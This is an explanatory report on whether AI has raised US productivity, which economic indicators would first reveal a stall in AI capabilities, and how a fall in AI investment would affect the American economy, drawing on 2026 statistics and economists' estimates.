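AI has probably raised American productivity a little, but the gain is too small to identify in the national figures. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but much of that pickup came before firms had generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Studies of individual workers find much larger gains on single tasks, but most of those gains do not carry over to the whole economy.

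### The official figures

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The actual gain over those three months was about 1.2%, which would compound to 4.9% if the pace lasted a year. Quarterly rates are volatile, and growth over the full year was 2.4%. The table compares this with earlier figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

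| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth since 2019 has only returned to its long-run average after an unusually weak decade. Still, output per hour is nearly 5% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at that decade's rate of 1.5% a year.

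Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, attributes a small part of this to AI. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports Furman's estimate that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019 and that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total. Furman's average matches the figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published in September, before its annual revision raised it to 2.2%. Half a point is about a tenth of the gain over the old trend. That works out to less than 0.15 points a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

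An effect that small is hard to detect because revisions to the published data are larger. In November 2026 the Bureau raised its growth figures for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each. It also raised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, and a month later raised growth in the third quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%.

### Why most of the pickup is probably not AI

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues look for AI's effects on investment, prices, jobs and productivity, mostly using evidence available by June 2026. They find that the effects are easy to see in data center construction and memory chip prices but much harder to see in productivity. They conclude that the recent pickup in productivity probably comes from causes that predate generative AI.

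The faster average for productivity growth covers almost seven years, and ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three. Growth from 2023 to 2025 averaged 2.5% a year, only slightly more than in the period as a whole. The pandemic distorted both output and hours in the earlier years, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that AI has added at most a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, unless growth would otherwise have slowed.

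Workers also don't use AI very intensively. Over 40% of workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it daily, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a summary of the Fed paper by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Firms tend to use AI in a few departments, such as marketing or IT, and relatively little in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-run growth.

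Weak hiring is one possible cause of the productivity growth that has little to do with AI. Since late 2019, business output has grown by 2.7% a year and hours worked by only 0.4%. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said that slow labor force growth is holding down total hours. When firms add few people, each worker has more equipment and fewer workers are beginners. But low turnover can also hurt productivity, because fewer people move to jobs that suit them better.

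Statisticians may also be undercounting hours. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, explains that businesses usually include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau. The Bureau later corrects those headcounts using state unemployment insurance records, which leave these workers out. If the correction removed an extra 0.3% of hours actually worked each year, it would add about 0.3 points to measured productivity growth, twice Furman's yearly estimate for AI.

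In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cut its estimates of hours for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took a large upward revision that month as a sign that AI's gains had reached the national data. Firms may have needed fewer hours because of AI. But Fleming's undercount would also produce a revision that comes entirely from lower hours, so the revision is weak evidence for either explanation.

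Fleming thinks a productivity revival is under way and that technology companies are contributing a good deal to it. He estimated trend productivity growth at 2.5% a year in early 2026, the best since the boom of 1997 to 2005. By 2025, half of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had built AI deeply into their processes, compared with fewer than 6% of the other companies in the index.

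### Adjusting for how hard people work

Output per hour can also rise because people and machines are working harder. Suppose a delivery company gets 4% more orders and handles them with the same vans, drivers and working hours because the drivers spend less time waiting between jobs. Standard measures would show a 4% gain in TFP even though the company's technology hadn't improved, and the gain would vanish when orders fell.

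The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series, developed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove this effect:

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

Utilization is how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. Nobody can observe it directly across a whole economy, so Fernald infers it from average hours per worker in each industry. Hiring is slow and costly, so a firm with a sudden rise in orders usually asks its staff to work longer and harder. If hours per worker in an industry rise above trend, Fernald assumes effort and machine use have risen too, by an amount based on that industry's past.

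Utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) can grow far more slowly than headline productivity because it excludes gains from extra capital and skills, and from harder work. TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025 before this adjustment. If utilization had risen by 0.6% that year, adjusted TFP would have grown by 0.2%. In a recession the adjustment usually raises TFP growth, because firms keep staff they can't fully use.

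Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, thinks some of the recent productivity growth comes from people working harder. It found that average weekly hours in the private sector had stayed near 34 for three years while output rose. It calls this a "utilization squeeze" and doubts that all of the growth will last once firms have no slack left.

If hours per worker haven't risen, however, Fernald's method should show little increase in utilization and subtract little from TFP growth over those three years. The national average is only a rough guide to the adjusted series because it can hide changes in particular industries. Hiring Lab could still be right if short-staffed firms are getting more effort out of the same working day, which Fernald's method would miss. Strong demand, including from AI investment itself, could have that effect.

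### Did TFP fall in 2026?

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more pessimistic. He told Feng that TFP did not drive the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and that it has fallen in 2026. He said, roughly, that the same workers with the same equipment were producing less.

The growth-accounting identity can test this. If capital and skills together contributed 1.3 points in 2026, as they did in 2025, then growth in output per hour minus 1.3 points is an estimate of TFP growth. The table uses figures available around the time Mihov spoke in July, as well as later ones. The half-year figure comes from *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

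| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate | Implied TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026, as published in May | 0.8% | −0.5% |
| First half of 2026, as published in August | 1.2% | −0.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026, revised | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Mihov's claim was reasonable given the data he had, but it does not fit the newer data. For TFP to have fallen over the year to the third quarter, capital and skills would have had to contribute more than 2.4 points. If skills again contributed 0.4 points, capital per hour would have had to grow by about 5%, more than twice as fast as in 2025. The data center boom has probably raised capital growth, but hardly by that much.

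His claim about 2025 is better supported. TFP contributed only about a third of that year's productivity growth, and some of that third may reflect higher utilization or errors in the hours data. So a year of strong growth in output per hour is not by itself evidence that AI has made firms more efficient.

### What workers gain

The clearest evidence that AI can raise productivity comes from experiments on individual tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) collects several. In one, Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with the assistant finished almost 56% faster. In another, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support staff whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare how many problems people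 solved per hour with and without the assistant, and they found the 14% gain that Frey cites.

Both studies used tools much weaker than today's. They also measured tasks that suited AI, so even a precise result is weak evidence of how much time AI saves over a whole working week.

The Harvard economist David Deming has tried to measure that directly with a survey, which he described to the Hoover Institution (2025). Deming and his co-authors copied the questions, order and timing of the Current Population Survey, which the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate, and added questions about generative AI. They used quotas and weights to make their sample resemble the American workforce. About 24% of respondents had used generative AI at work in the previous week, and roughly 10% had used it every working day.

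Users estimated that AI saved them 5.4% of their working hours. Across all workers, including those who never used it, the saving was 1.4%.

These answers roughly agree with the experiments. Deming estimates that people were using AI during 1–5% of all working hours. If AI saved another 1.4% of hours, it must have cut the time needed for those tasks by 22–58%. That range is wide, but the rough agreement makes the 1.4% figure more believable than a survey answer alone would be.

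People can still misjudge how much time they save, as METR's early experiment with programmers showed. Saving time also may not lead to more output. Deming gives the example of an employee who has two days to write a memo, finishes it with AI in two hours and goes to a bar. The employee is better off, but national productivity hasn't changed. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates of AI's gains assume people use all the saved time productively. If they used half of it, Deming's figure would imply a productivity gain of about 0.7%, close to Furman's estimate.

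In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. They similarly found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives thought they had made. Part of the difference may arise because better products and faster service take time to bring in revenue. Executives may also have been too optimistic about their gains.

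### Why the gains shrink

A large gain on one task can become a small one for the economy, as the calculation below shows. Its first row uses the result of the Copilot experiment, and the other assumptions are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One coding task | AI cuts the time by 56% | 56% |
| A programmer's whole week | Similar tasks take up 30% of it | 17% |
| All programmers | Half use AI this effectively | 8% |
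| Extra output | Half of the saved time goes into more work | 4% |
| The whole economy | Programmers do 5% of all work | 0.2% |

A programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for a colleague to review it or a customer to approve it. Rinehart (2026) testified to the Senate that AI can leave quality unchanged or make it worse when a task is beyond the model's abilities or people rely too much on AI. Fixing the resulting mistakes uses up some of the time AI saves elsewhere.

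Even a real gain at one firm may come at another's expense. Baslandze and colleagues found that the benefits came mainly through innovation and demand rather than lower costs. If a travel agency uses AI to write better advertisements and takes customers from a competitor, its revenue per worker rises while the competitor's falls. A study of the first agency would find a productivity gain that the economy as a whole doesn't have. If the agency instead used AI to create a service that people couldn't buy before, the economy would gain too.

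Averages also hide large differences between firms, which Furman divides into three groups. Most haven't adopted AI on a large scale. Others have hired people to work out how to use it but have little to show for it yet, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If that 10% became 10% more productive, another 15% became 3% less productive and the rest didn't change, the average gain across firms of equal size would be 0.55%. So Furman's half a point is compatible with large gains at some companies.

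AI's effect should appear first where people use it most. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the sector's productivity growth has been unusually rapid since generative AI arrived, and well above that of the whole economy. This is probably the best sign of AI in the official data so far, but it has two weaknesses. Many technology firms already used older kinds of AI heavily. The sector also sells AI, so its output can rise because customers are buying models, even if its own staff are no more efficient.

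### The productivity J-curve

Some economists think measured productivity understates what AI has already achieved. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to spend time redesigning its work and training its staff. That effort creates something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

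Take a firm that normally produces 1,000 units in 1,000 hours and spends 50 of those hours one year reorganizing its work around AI.

| | Hours on production | Hours on reorganization | Units produced | Measured units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| During | 950 | 50 | 950 | 0.95 |
| After | 1,000 | 0 | 1,100 | 1.10 |

In the middle year, productivity seems to fall by 5%. If statisticians counted the new way of working as an investment, as they would a new machine, and valued it at 50 units, there would be no fall. The later 10% gain is partly a return on that earlier effort, so the official figures exaggerate how suddenly the firm improved.

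Electricity is the standard precedent. Early factories used shafts and belts to carry power from a central steam engine to their machines. Baily and colleagues explain that electric motors saved some energy even in the old layout, but also let owners arrange factories more flexibly. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, makes the same comparison in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) and expects AI to require costly experiments, retraining and reorganization.

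A J-curve could hide an effect about as large as the one economists are looking for. If a tenth of the economy were in the middle row of the table, national productivity would be 0.5% lower than otherwise, enough to offset Furman's whole estimate. But people can also use the theory to explain away almost any disappointing figure, because a technology that doesn't work and one that hasn't produced gains yet look the same for a while. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings, a result that fits either case.

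Data on how people spend their working hours could help tell them apart. For a 2% productivity gain to be hidden, roughly 2% of all working hours, the equivalent of about three million full-time workers, would have to go into uncounted reorganization and training. If surveys found that firms were mostly buying subscriptions and leaving employees to experiment, hidden investment on that scale would be implausible. The shallow use that Baslandze and colleagues found already makes a very large hidden gain unlikely.

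The theory would also be weaker if firms that finished reorganizing did no better than similar firms that hadn't started. About 15% of the S&P 500's technology companies had built AI deeply into their work by 2021, so researchers could now compare them with slower adopters. Firms that began with generative AI need more time. If they are still no more productive several years after they stop spending heavily on reorganization, the simpler explanation is that AI didn't help them much.

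## Which economic signs would reveal a stall first?

The price of renting AI chips would probably give the earliest useful sign of a stall, because it changes daily and depends directly on how much people want to train and run models. Share prices can react faster, but they also react to many other things. Revenue, investment and chip sales would take months to change, and productivity could take years. In autumn 2026, these signs are consistent with a fall in share prices and perhaps the start of an investment downturn, but not with a capability stall.

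### Chip rents and the price of model output

Several firms publish chip rental prices, using different methods. The research firm SemiAnalysis combines hourly prices from many cloud companies and, for Nvidia's H100 chip, adds surveys of contract prices, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Other indexes use only completed deals or only advertised prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an index with its own past is therefore safer than comparing it with another index.

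Even then, an index can miss a change in the market. SemiAnalysis' main H100 index was $2.80 in both November 2025 and March 2026, but by March, chips without a long contract had sold out and contract prices had risen by about 40%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the price rise to demand for Claude and for open models.

Rents for newer chips rose much more. The investor Tunguz, using an index by the data company Ornn, reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The same index peaked near $10 on November 8 and then fell, as did rents for two other chips. The figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese report on cuts in chip rents.

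| Chip | Peak | Rent per hour in late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B300 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

Todd notes that the price of compute has usually dropped by about 30% a year as chips became more efficient, or about 1.5% every two weeks. The November falls were much faster, but a B200 still cost almost four times as much to rent in late November as in March.

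Prices for renting AI chips at a future date can reveal falling expectations before current rents do. A new index, the GPU Forward Curve, tracks these prices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of AI chips, is offering about 50,000 older H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them. In November, SpaceX also cut its rates for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, the price large customers already paid.

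Weaker demand is only one possible reason for the cuts. SpaceX will add many newer chips in 2027, so it has good reason to rent out the old ones quickly. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may also free capacity for others. Musk says that only smaller deployments are getting cheaper and that some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is useful because training a frontier model takes a large connected cluster. A capability stall should therefore make those clusters cheaper relative to small groups of chips.

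The price of model output is harder to interpret. On December 1, 2026, S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for compute on four Nvidia chips, as 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. Some prices are per hour and others are per million output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. If a chip rents for $9 an hour and produces three million tokens in that time, the compute costs $3 per million tokens. Better software that doubled the output would cut this to $1.50 even if demand stayed the same.

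Falling token prices are normal while AI is progressing, so a better sign of a capability stall would be a shrinking gap between what customers pay for the newest model and for last year's. If new models were hardly better, few customers would pay extra for them.

### Revenue of AI developers

Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest measure to game. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months. These figures imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second.

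Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so dollar increases are more informative. Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.5 billion in the third, a mild slowdown. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year.

A chip shortage could cause the same slowdown as weak demand, since a company can't sell answers it lacks the compute to generate. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which it probably wouldn't have needed if it had too few customers.

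OpenAI's figures look worse. The Chinese business news site 每经网 (2026) reports in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the company largely blamed a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had ranked second on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

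Customers may have moved to Anthropic, so the companies' combined revenue is a better measure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If it grew by another 47% in the fourth quarter while OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, their combined revenue would rise by about 27%, or 2.6-fold at an annual rate. That would be slower than the 3.2-fold growth Todd found for frontier companies in 2024. In a capability stall, growth should slow at most developers at about the same time, because none of them could attract customers with a much better model.

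### Investment plans and chip sales

The large cloud companies report capital spending every quarter and usually say how much they plan to spend next. Their free cash flow is the cash from their operations minus that spending. A company that earns $150 billion from operations and spends $170 billion on data centers has a free cash flow of minus $20 billion and must cover the gap with savings or new funding. Capital spending is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would make the combined free cash flow of the five largest spenders negative.

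Free cash flow can recover because AI investments start to pay off or because companies stop building, so it is hard to interpret without spending figures. Spending may also fall for reasons other than weak demand, such as construction pauses. UBS analysts estimated that these pauses could put around 30% of expected American data center additions in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

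In a stall, contracts may change before official spending figures do. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, but only $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, under a contract that could end early, with 90 days' notice after the start of 2027, if plans change or a cheaper supplier appears. Anthropic executives have said the arrangement won't continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk says the company will probably want more.

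Chip sales usually change later because customers order well in advance. Epoch AI estimates these sales each quarter from company reports and other data. Through mid-2026, the computing power of newly sold chips was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. A pause between chip generations or new export restrictions could reduce sales even if AI companies wanted more compute.

Nvidia's sales are the most important single figure, but on December 4 the company confirmed that its quarterly filing would be late. It had found a material weakness in its financial controls and said senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as its rules required. Readers have reason to treat its accounts with more caution, but these problems are not evidence of whether models are improving.

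### Credit and share prices

Lenders' views show up in bond yields and in the prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's failure to repay. At a spread of five percentage points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $500,000 a year. On November 5 the five-year spread for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record high. Investors were worried about returns on AI spending, but interest rates had also been rising since late summer, and higher rates make heavily indebted companies riskier whatever happens to AI.

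Credit can also run short because many lenders will finance a group of chips only if a financially strong company leases it or guarantees the debt. SemiAnalysis warns that once the largest cloud companies can't guarantee any more deals, lenders will have no more projects to finance on these terms. Construction would then slow even if customers were waiting for the chips.

Share prices were the most dramatic signal in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite peaked on October 6 and had fallen about 12% by November 5, the second straight day of heavy selling after the midterm elections. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported another fall of more than 4% in the Nasdaq 100 on November 25. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that the Composite closed at 24,187 on December 4, within 1% of its level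 a month earlier.

That day's trading fits poorly with fears of a capability stall. An index of chip shares fell by 6.4%, but Anthropic's shares rose by more than 4% to a record. If investors had expected models to stop improving, they should have sold shares in Anthropic, whose main product is a model. But the rise may have had another cause. Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq-100, and index funds were expected to buy roughly $6 billion of its shares, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

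Some of the selling may have been a response to progress. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell said that warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare to upgrade encryption quickly had unsettled markets that week. He also thought investors feared that AI spending was out of line with the returns it could currently generate, a concern they could have even if models were improving rapidly.

### Business surveys and productivity

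The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses measures AI adoption, which had reached about 40% at large companies in October 2026 and was still rising. The survey would be slow to reveal a stall in AI capabilities. Many firms have yet to adopt existing models, so adoption could keep rising steadily for years after the best models stopped improving.

Productivity figures would show a stall last. Output per hour grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but weak hiring, revisions or changes in how hard people work can easily hide AI's effect. Developers and their lenders would probably have known about a stall long before it appeared in these figures.

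### Todd's check in reverse

In spring 2026, Todd checked whether AI had begun to accelerate by looking at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices. He also listed readings that would settle the question over the next few months. He did not conclude much from Claude Mythos Preview alone, since Anthropic might have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute. One disappointing model would likewise be weak evidence of a stall, because its developer may only have spent less on training or made a mistake.

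The table applies his method in reverse.

| Todd's measure | Reading that would suggest a stall | Reading in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Several releases from different developers fall well below the ECI trend | Claude Fable 5.2 was about six points above it |
| Revenue | Growth slows across frontier developers | Anthropic slowed to 47% a quarter; OpenAI was flat for two months |
| Researchers' productivity | New models no longer make researchers more productive | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |
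| Compute prices | Rents fall much faster than 30% a year for many months | Rents fell quickly in November after a very large rise |

The benchmark reading is the strongest evidence against a capability stall, and METR's estimate supports it. The revenue evidence is mixed. Todd had asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow toward OpenAI's usual three- to fourfold. By the third quarter, its growth had slowed to 4.7-fold. He had thought it might slow once Anthropic could no longer grow by taking so much of OpenAI's market.

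Researchers probably overestimate how much AI raises their productivity, but changes in their estimates can still be informative. At Anthropic, the typical estimate rose from about twofold with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to fourfold with Mythos. If researchers exaggerate by a similar proportion each time, their estimates would level off during a stall.

Compute prices are the weakest of the four signs. Todd reasons that the rent for a chip should approach the value of the work it can do. He assumed that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs about ten AI workers. Each worker would then cost 20 cents an hour, so rents could rise a lot as models became more useful. But this reasoning holds only while chips are scarce. If developers built too many, competition would push rents down even if each AI worker became more capable.

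Tunguz found that B200 rental prices jumped around every major model release from September 2025 to spring 2026. But in November, prices fell while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places on the ECI. This might mean that better models no longer increase demand for chips as much, which would concern investors more than researchers. The evidence is weak, though, because developers release models so often that almost any price change happens near a release.

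Together, the readings fit a fall in share prices and tighter credit, with early signs that the chip shortage was easing. They don't yet show an investment downturn, which would require actual spending to fall. The Census figures don't fit a halt in adoption.

### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates might show what investors expect from AI over a longer period. If people were sure that their incomes would soon multiply, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Companies would also want to borrow for profitable investments. More borrowing and less saving would push up real interest rates, which are rates minus expected inflation.

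A standard equation in economics expresses the saving part of the argument:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption next year. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

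The yield on ten-year American government bonds was 5.01% on December 4, 2026. If investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real rate would be about 2.5%, far below what the equation implies for explosive growth. The yield on inflation-protected government bonds, which the Treasury publishes daily, measures the real rate more directly.

The argument has force because an investor who was confident of explosive growth could profit by betting against long-term bonds. But a low real rate doesn't show that investors expect a stall, for several reasons:

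- Investors may consider explosive growth possible but unlikely. A 10% chance of 10% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth average to 2.8%, which would raise the real rate in the example by at most 0.8 points.
- Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, and they won't spend in advance if they expect the gains to go to other people.
- A ten-year bond says little about growth that investors expect to begin in 15 years.
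- Few investors may have thought seriously about explosive growth, and those who have might lose money for years before the market agreed with them.

Rates also move for ordinary reasons. The ten-year yield fell from 5.07% to 5.01% after a weak jobs report, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate the following week. Heavy borrowing for data centers can also raise real rates, even if nobody expects explosive growth. An investment downturn would reverse that effect, so a fall in rates alone could not distinguish a downturn from a capability stall.

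### Separating a capability stall from an investment downturn

The table lists the economic indicators roughly in the order in which they would give a useful sign.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Latest reading | What else could cause a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Daily or hourly indexes from Ornn, SemiAnalysis and S&P Global | B200 at $9.07 an hour, down 8.8% from its peak | New chips, freed capacity |
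| Price of model output | Developers' price lists, S&P Global's daily compute prices | No long record yet for the S&P series | More efficient chips or software |
| Developers' revenue | Anthropic's quarterly filings, press reports on OpenAI | Anthropic up 47% in a quarter, OpenAI flat for two months | Competition, too little compute |
| Investment and free cash flow | Cloud companies' quarterly results | More than $800 billion of spending projected for 2026 | Local opposition, costly credit |
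| Chip sales | Nvidia's results, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates | Computing power sold growing 2.5-fold a year | Gap between generations, export rules |
| Credit and share prices | Financial markets, daily | Nasdaq at 24,187 on December 4 | Interest rates, scandal, politics |
| Business use | Census Bureau survey | About 40% of large companies | Changes in the survey |
| Productivity | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Up 2.4% in a year | Hiring, revisions, the business cycle |

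Credit and share prices are low in the table because they give so many false alarms, even though they can move within minutes.

The clearest evidence of a capability stall would be if the ECI frontier stopped rising while leading developers' training compute kept growing. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, six months without progress would leave the frontier seven points below trend, more than the usual error of two or three points. The price premium for the newest models should shrink, and revenue growth should slow at several developers. Investment might stay high for a while because companies would have already ordered chips.

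In an investment downturn, cloud companies would cut their spending plans and chip sales would fall while new models still set records. The price of renting chips would help identify the cause. It should eventually rise if lenders had withdrawn but customers still wanted compute, because fewer new chips would be arriving, and it should fall if customers had lost interest.

The order of events matters because having less compute would later slow the models' improvement. If the ECI flattened before companies cut spending, a capability stall would be the more likely cause of the cuts, whereas cuts made a year before the flattening could have caused it.

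## What would a fall in AI investment do to the economy?

A fall in AI investment would slow American growth, but on its own it probably wouldn't cause a recession. The United States imports most of the equipment in its data centers, so foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss. A fall in share prices would be more dangerous, especially if it made lenders cautious throughout the economy.

### The two channels

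Bivens, the chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, explains that AI spending supports the American economy in two ways. Companies invest heavily in data centers and equipment, and people whose shares have gone up spend some of their gains.

The effect of the investment depends on where companies buy things, because GDP includes only domestic production:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

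If a cloud company pays $100 million for servers from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100 million and US GDP doesn't change. If it pays an American builder $100 million for a building to house them, GDP rises by about that much.

Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. If spending on American-made data centers rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds nothing more, and if it returns to 1%, it subtracts a point. The boost to growth can therefore end before investment falls. The research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

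For the second channel, economists estimate how much people spend out of each extra dollar of share wealth. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses an estimate of 2.7 cents from a study by Bigot and Espic. If share wealth fell by $3 trillion, one of the cases Chinn plots, households would spend about $81 billion less, or about 0.24% of GDP.

Consumer spending can slow even if share prices stop rising but don't fall. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to gains in share wealth. Without new gains, consumption growth might be about one percentage point lower. Consumption grew by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it would still be growing. Chinn doesn't expect this effect alone to make GDP shrink.

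### Furman's simulation

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used FRB/US, a Federal Reserve forecasting model, to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Actual spending rose above that trend in mid-2024 and exceeded it by 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went to imports. The share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. The direct addition to American output is then:

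1.3% of GDP × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The full model also gives 0.3%, though it includes effects that this multiplication leaves out. Construction workers spend their wages, which raises GDP further. But the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back home building and other investment. The two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

The import share is uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about 68% of the total cost. At Furman's import rates for computers and construction, the overall import share would be about 65% and the direct addition to GDP nearly 0.5%. Furman thinks trade data point to an import share above 75%, which would make the addition even smaller.

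The rise in AI share prices roughly doubles the total effect.

| Furman's simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centers and share gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centers alone, end of 2028, if extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centers alone, end of 2028, if it keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

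These figures measure only demand. They leave out any productivity gains from using AI or from the new equipment, so they don't show what the United States would lose in the long run if models stopped improving.

In the model, a bust lowers growth by almost as much as a boom raises it. If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. The OECD forecasts American growth of 2.4% in 2027, according to East Money's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期* (2026). Subtracting half a point would leave growth of 1.9%, far from a recession.

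Furman calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth" and questions whether it is right to predict only a mild effect from a fall in AI investment. He sees the stock market as the main risk.

There are good reasons to doubt the symmetry. In his simulation, people update their expectations from past patterns in the data, so a sudden loss of confidence in AI has less effect than it might in reality. Share prices can also fall much faster than they rose. Chinn warns that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty, which makes even firms that have nothing to do with AI delay investment and hiring.

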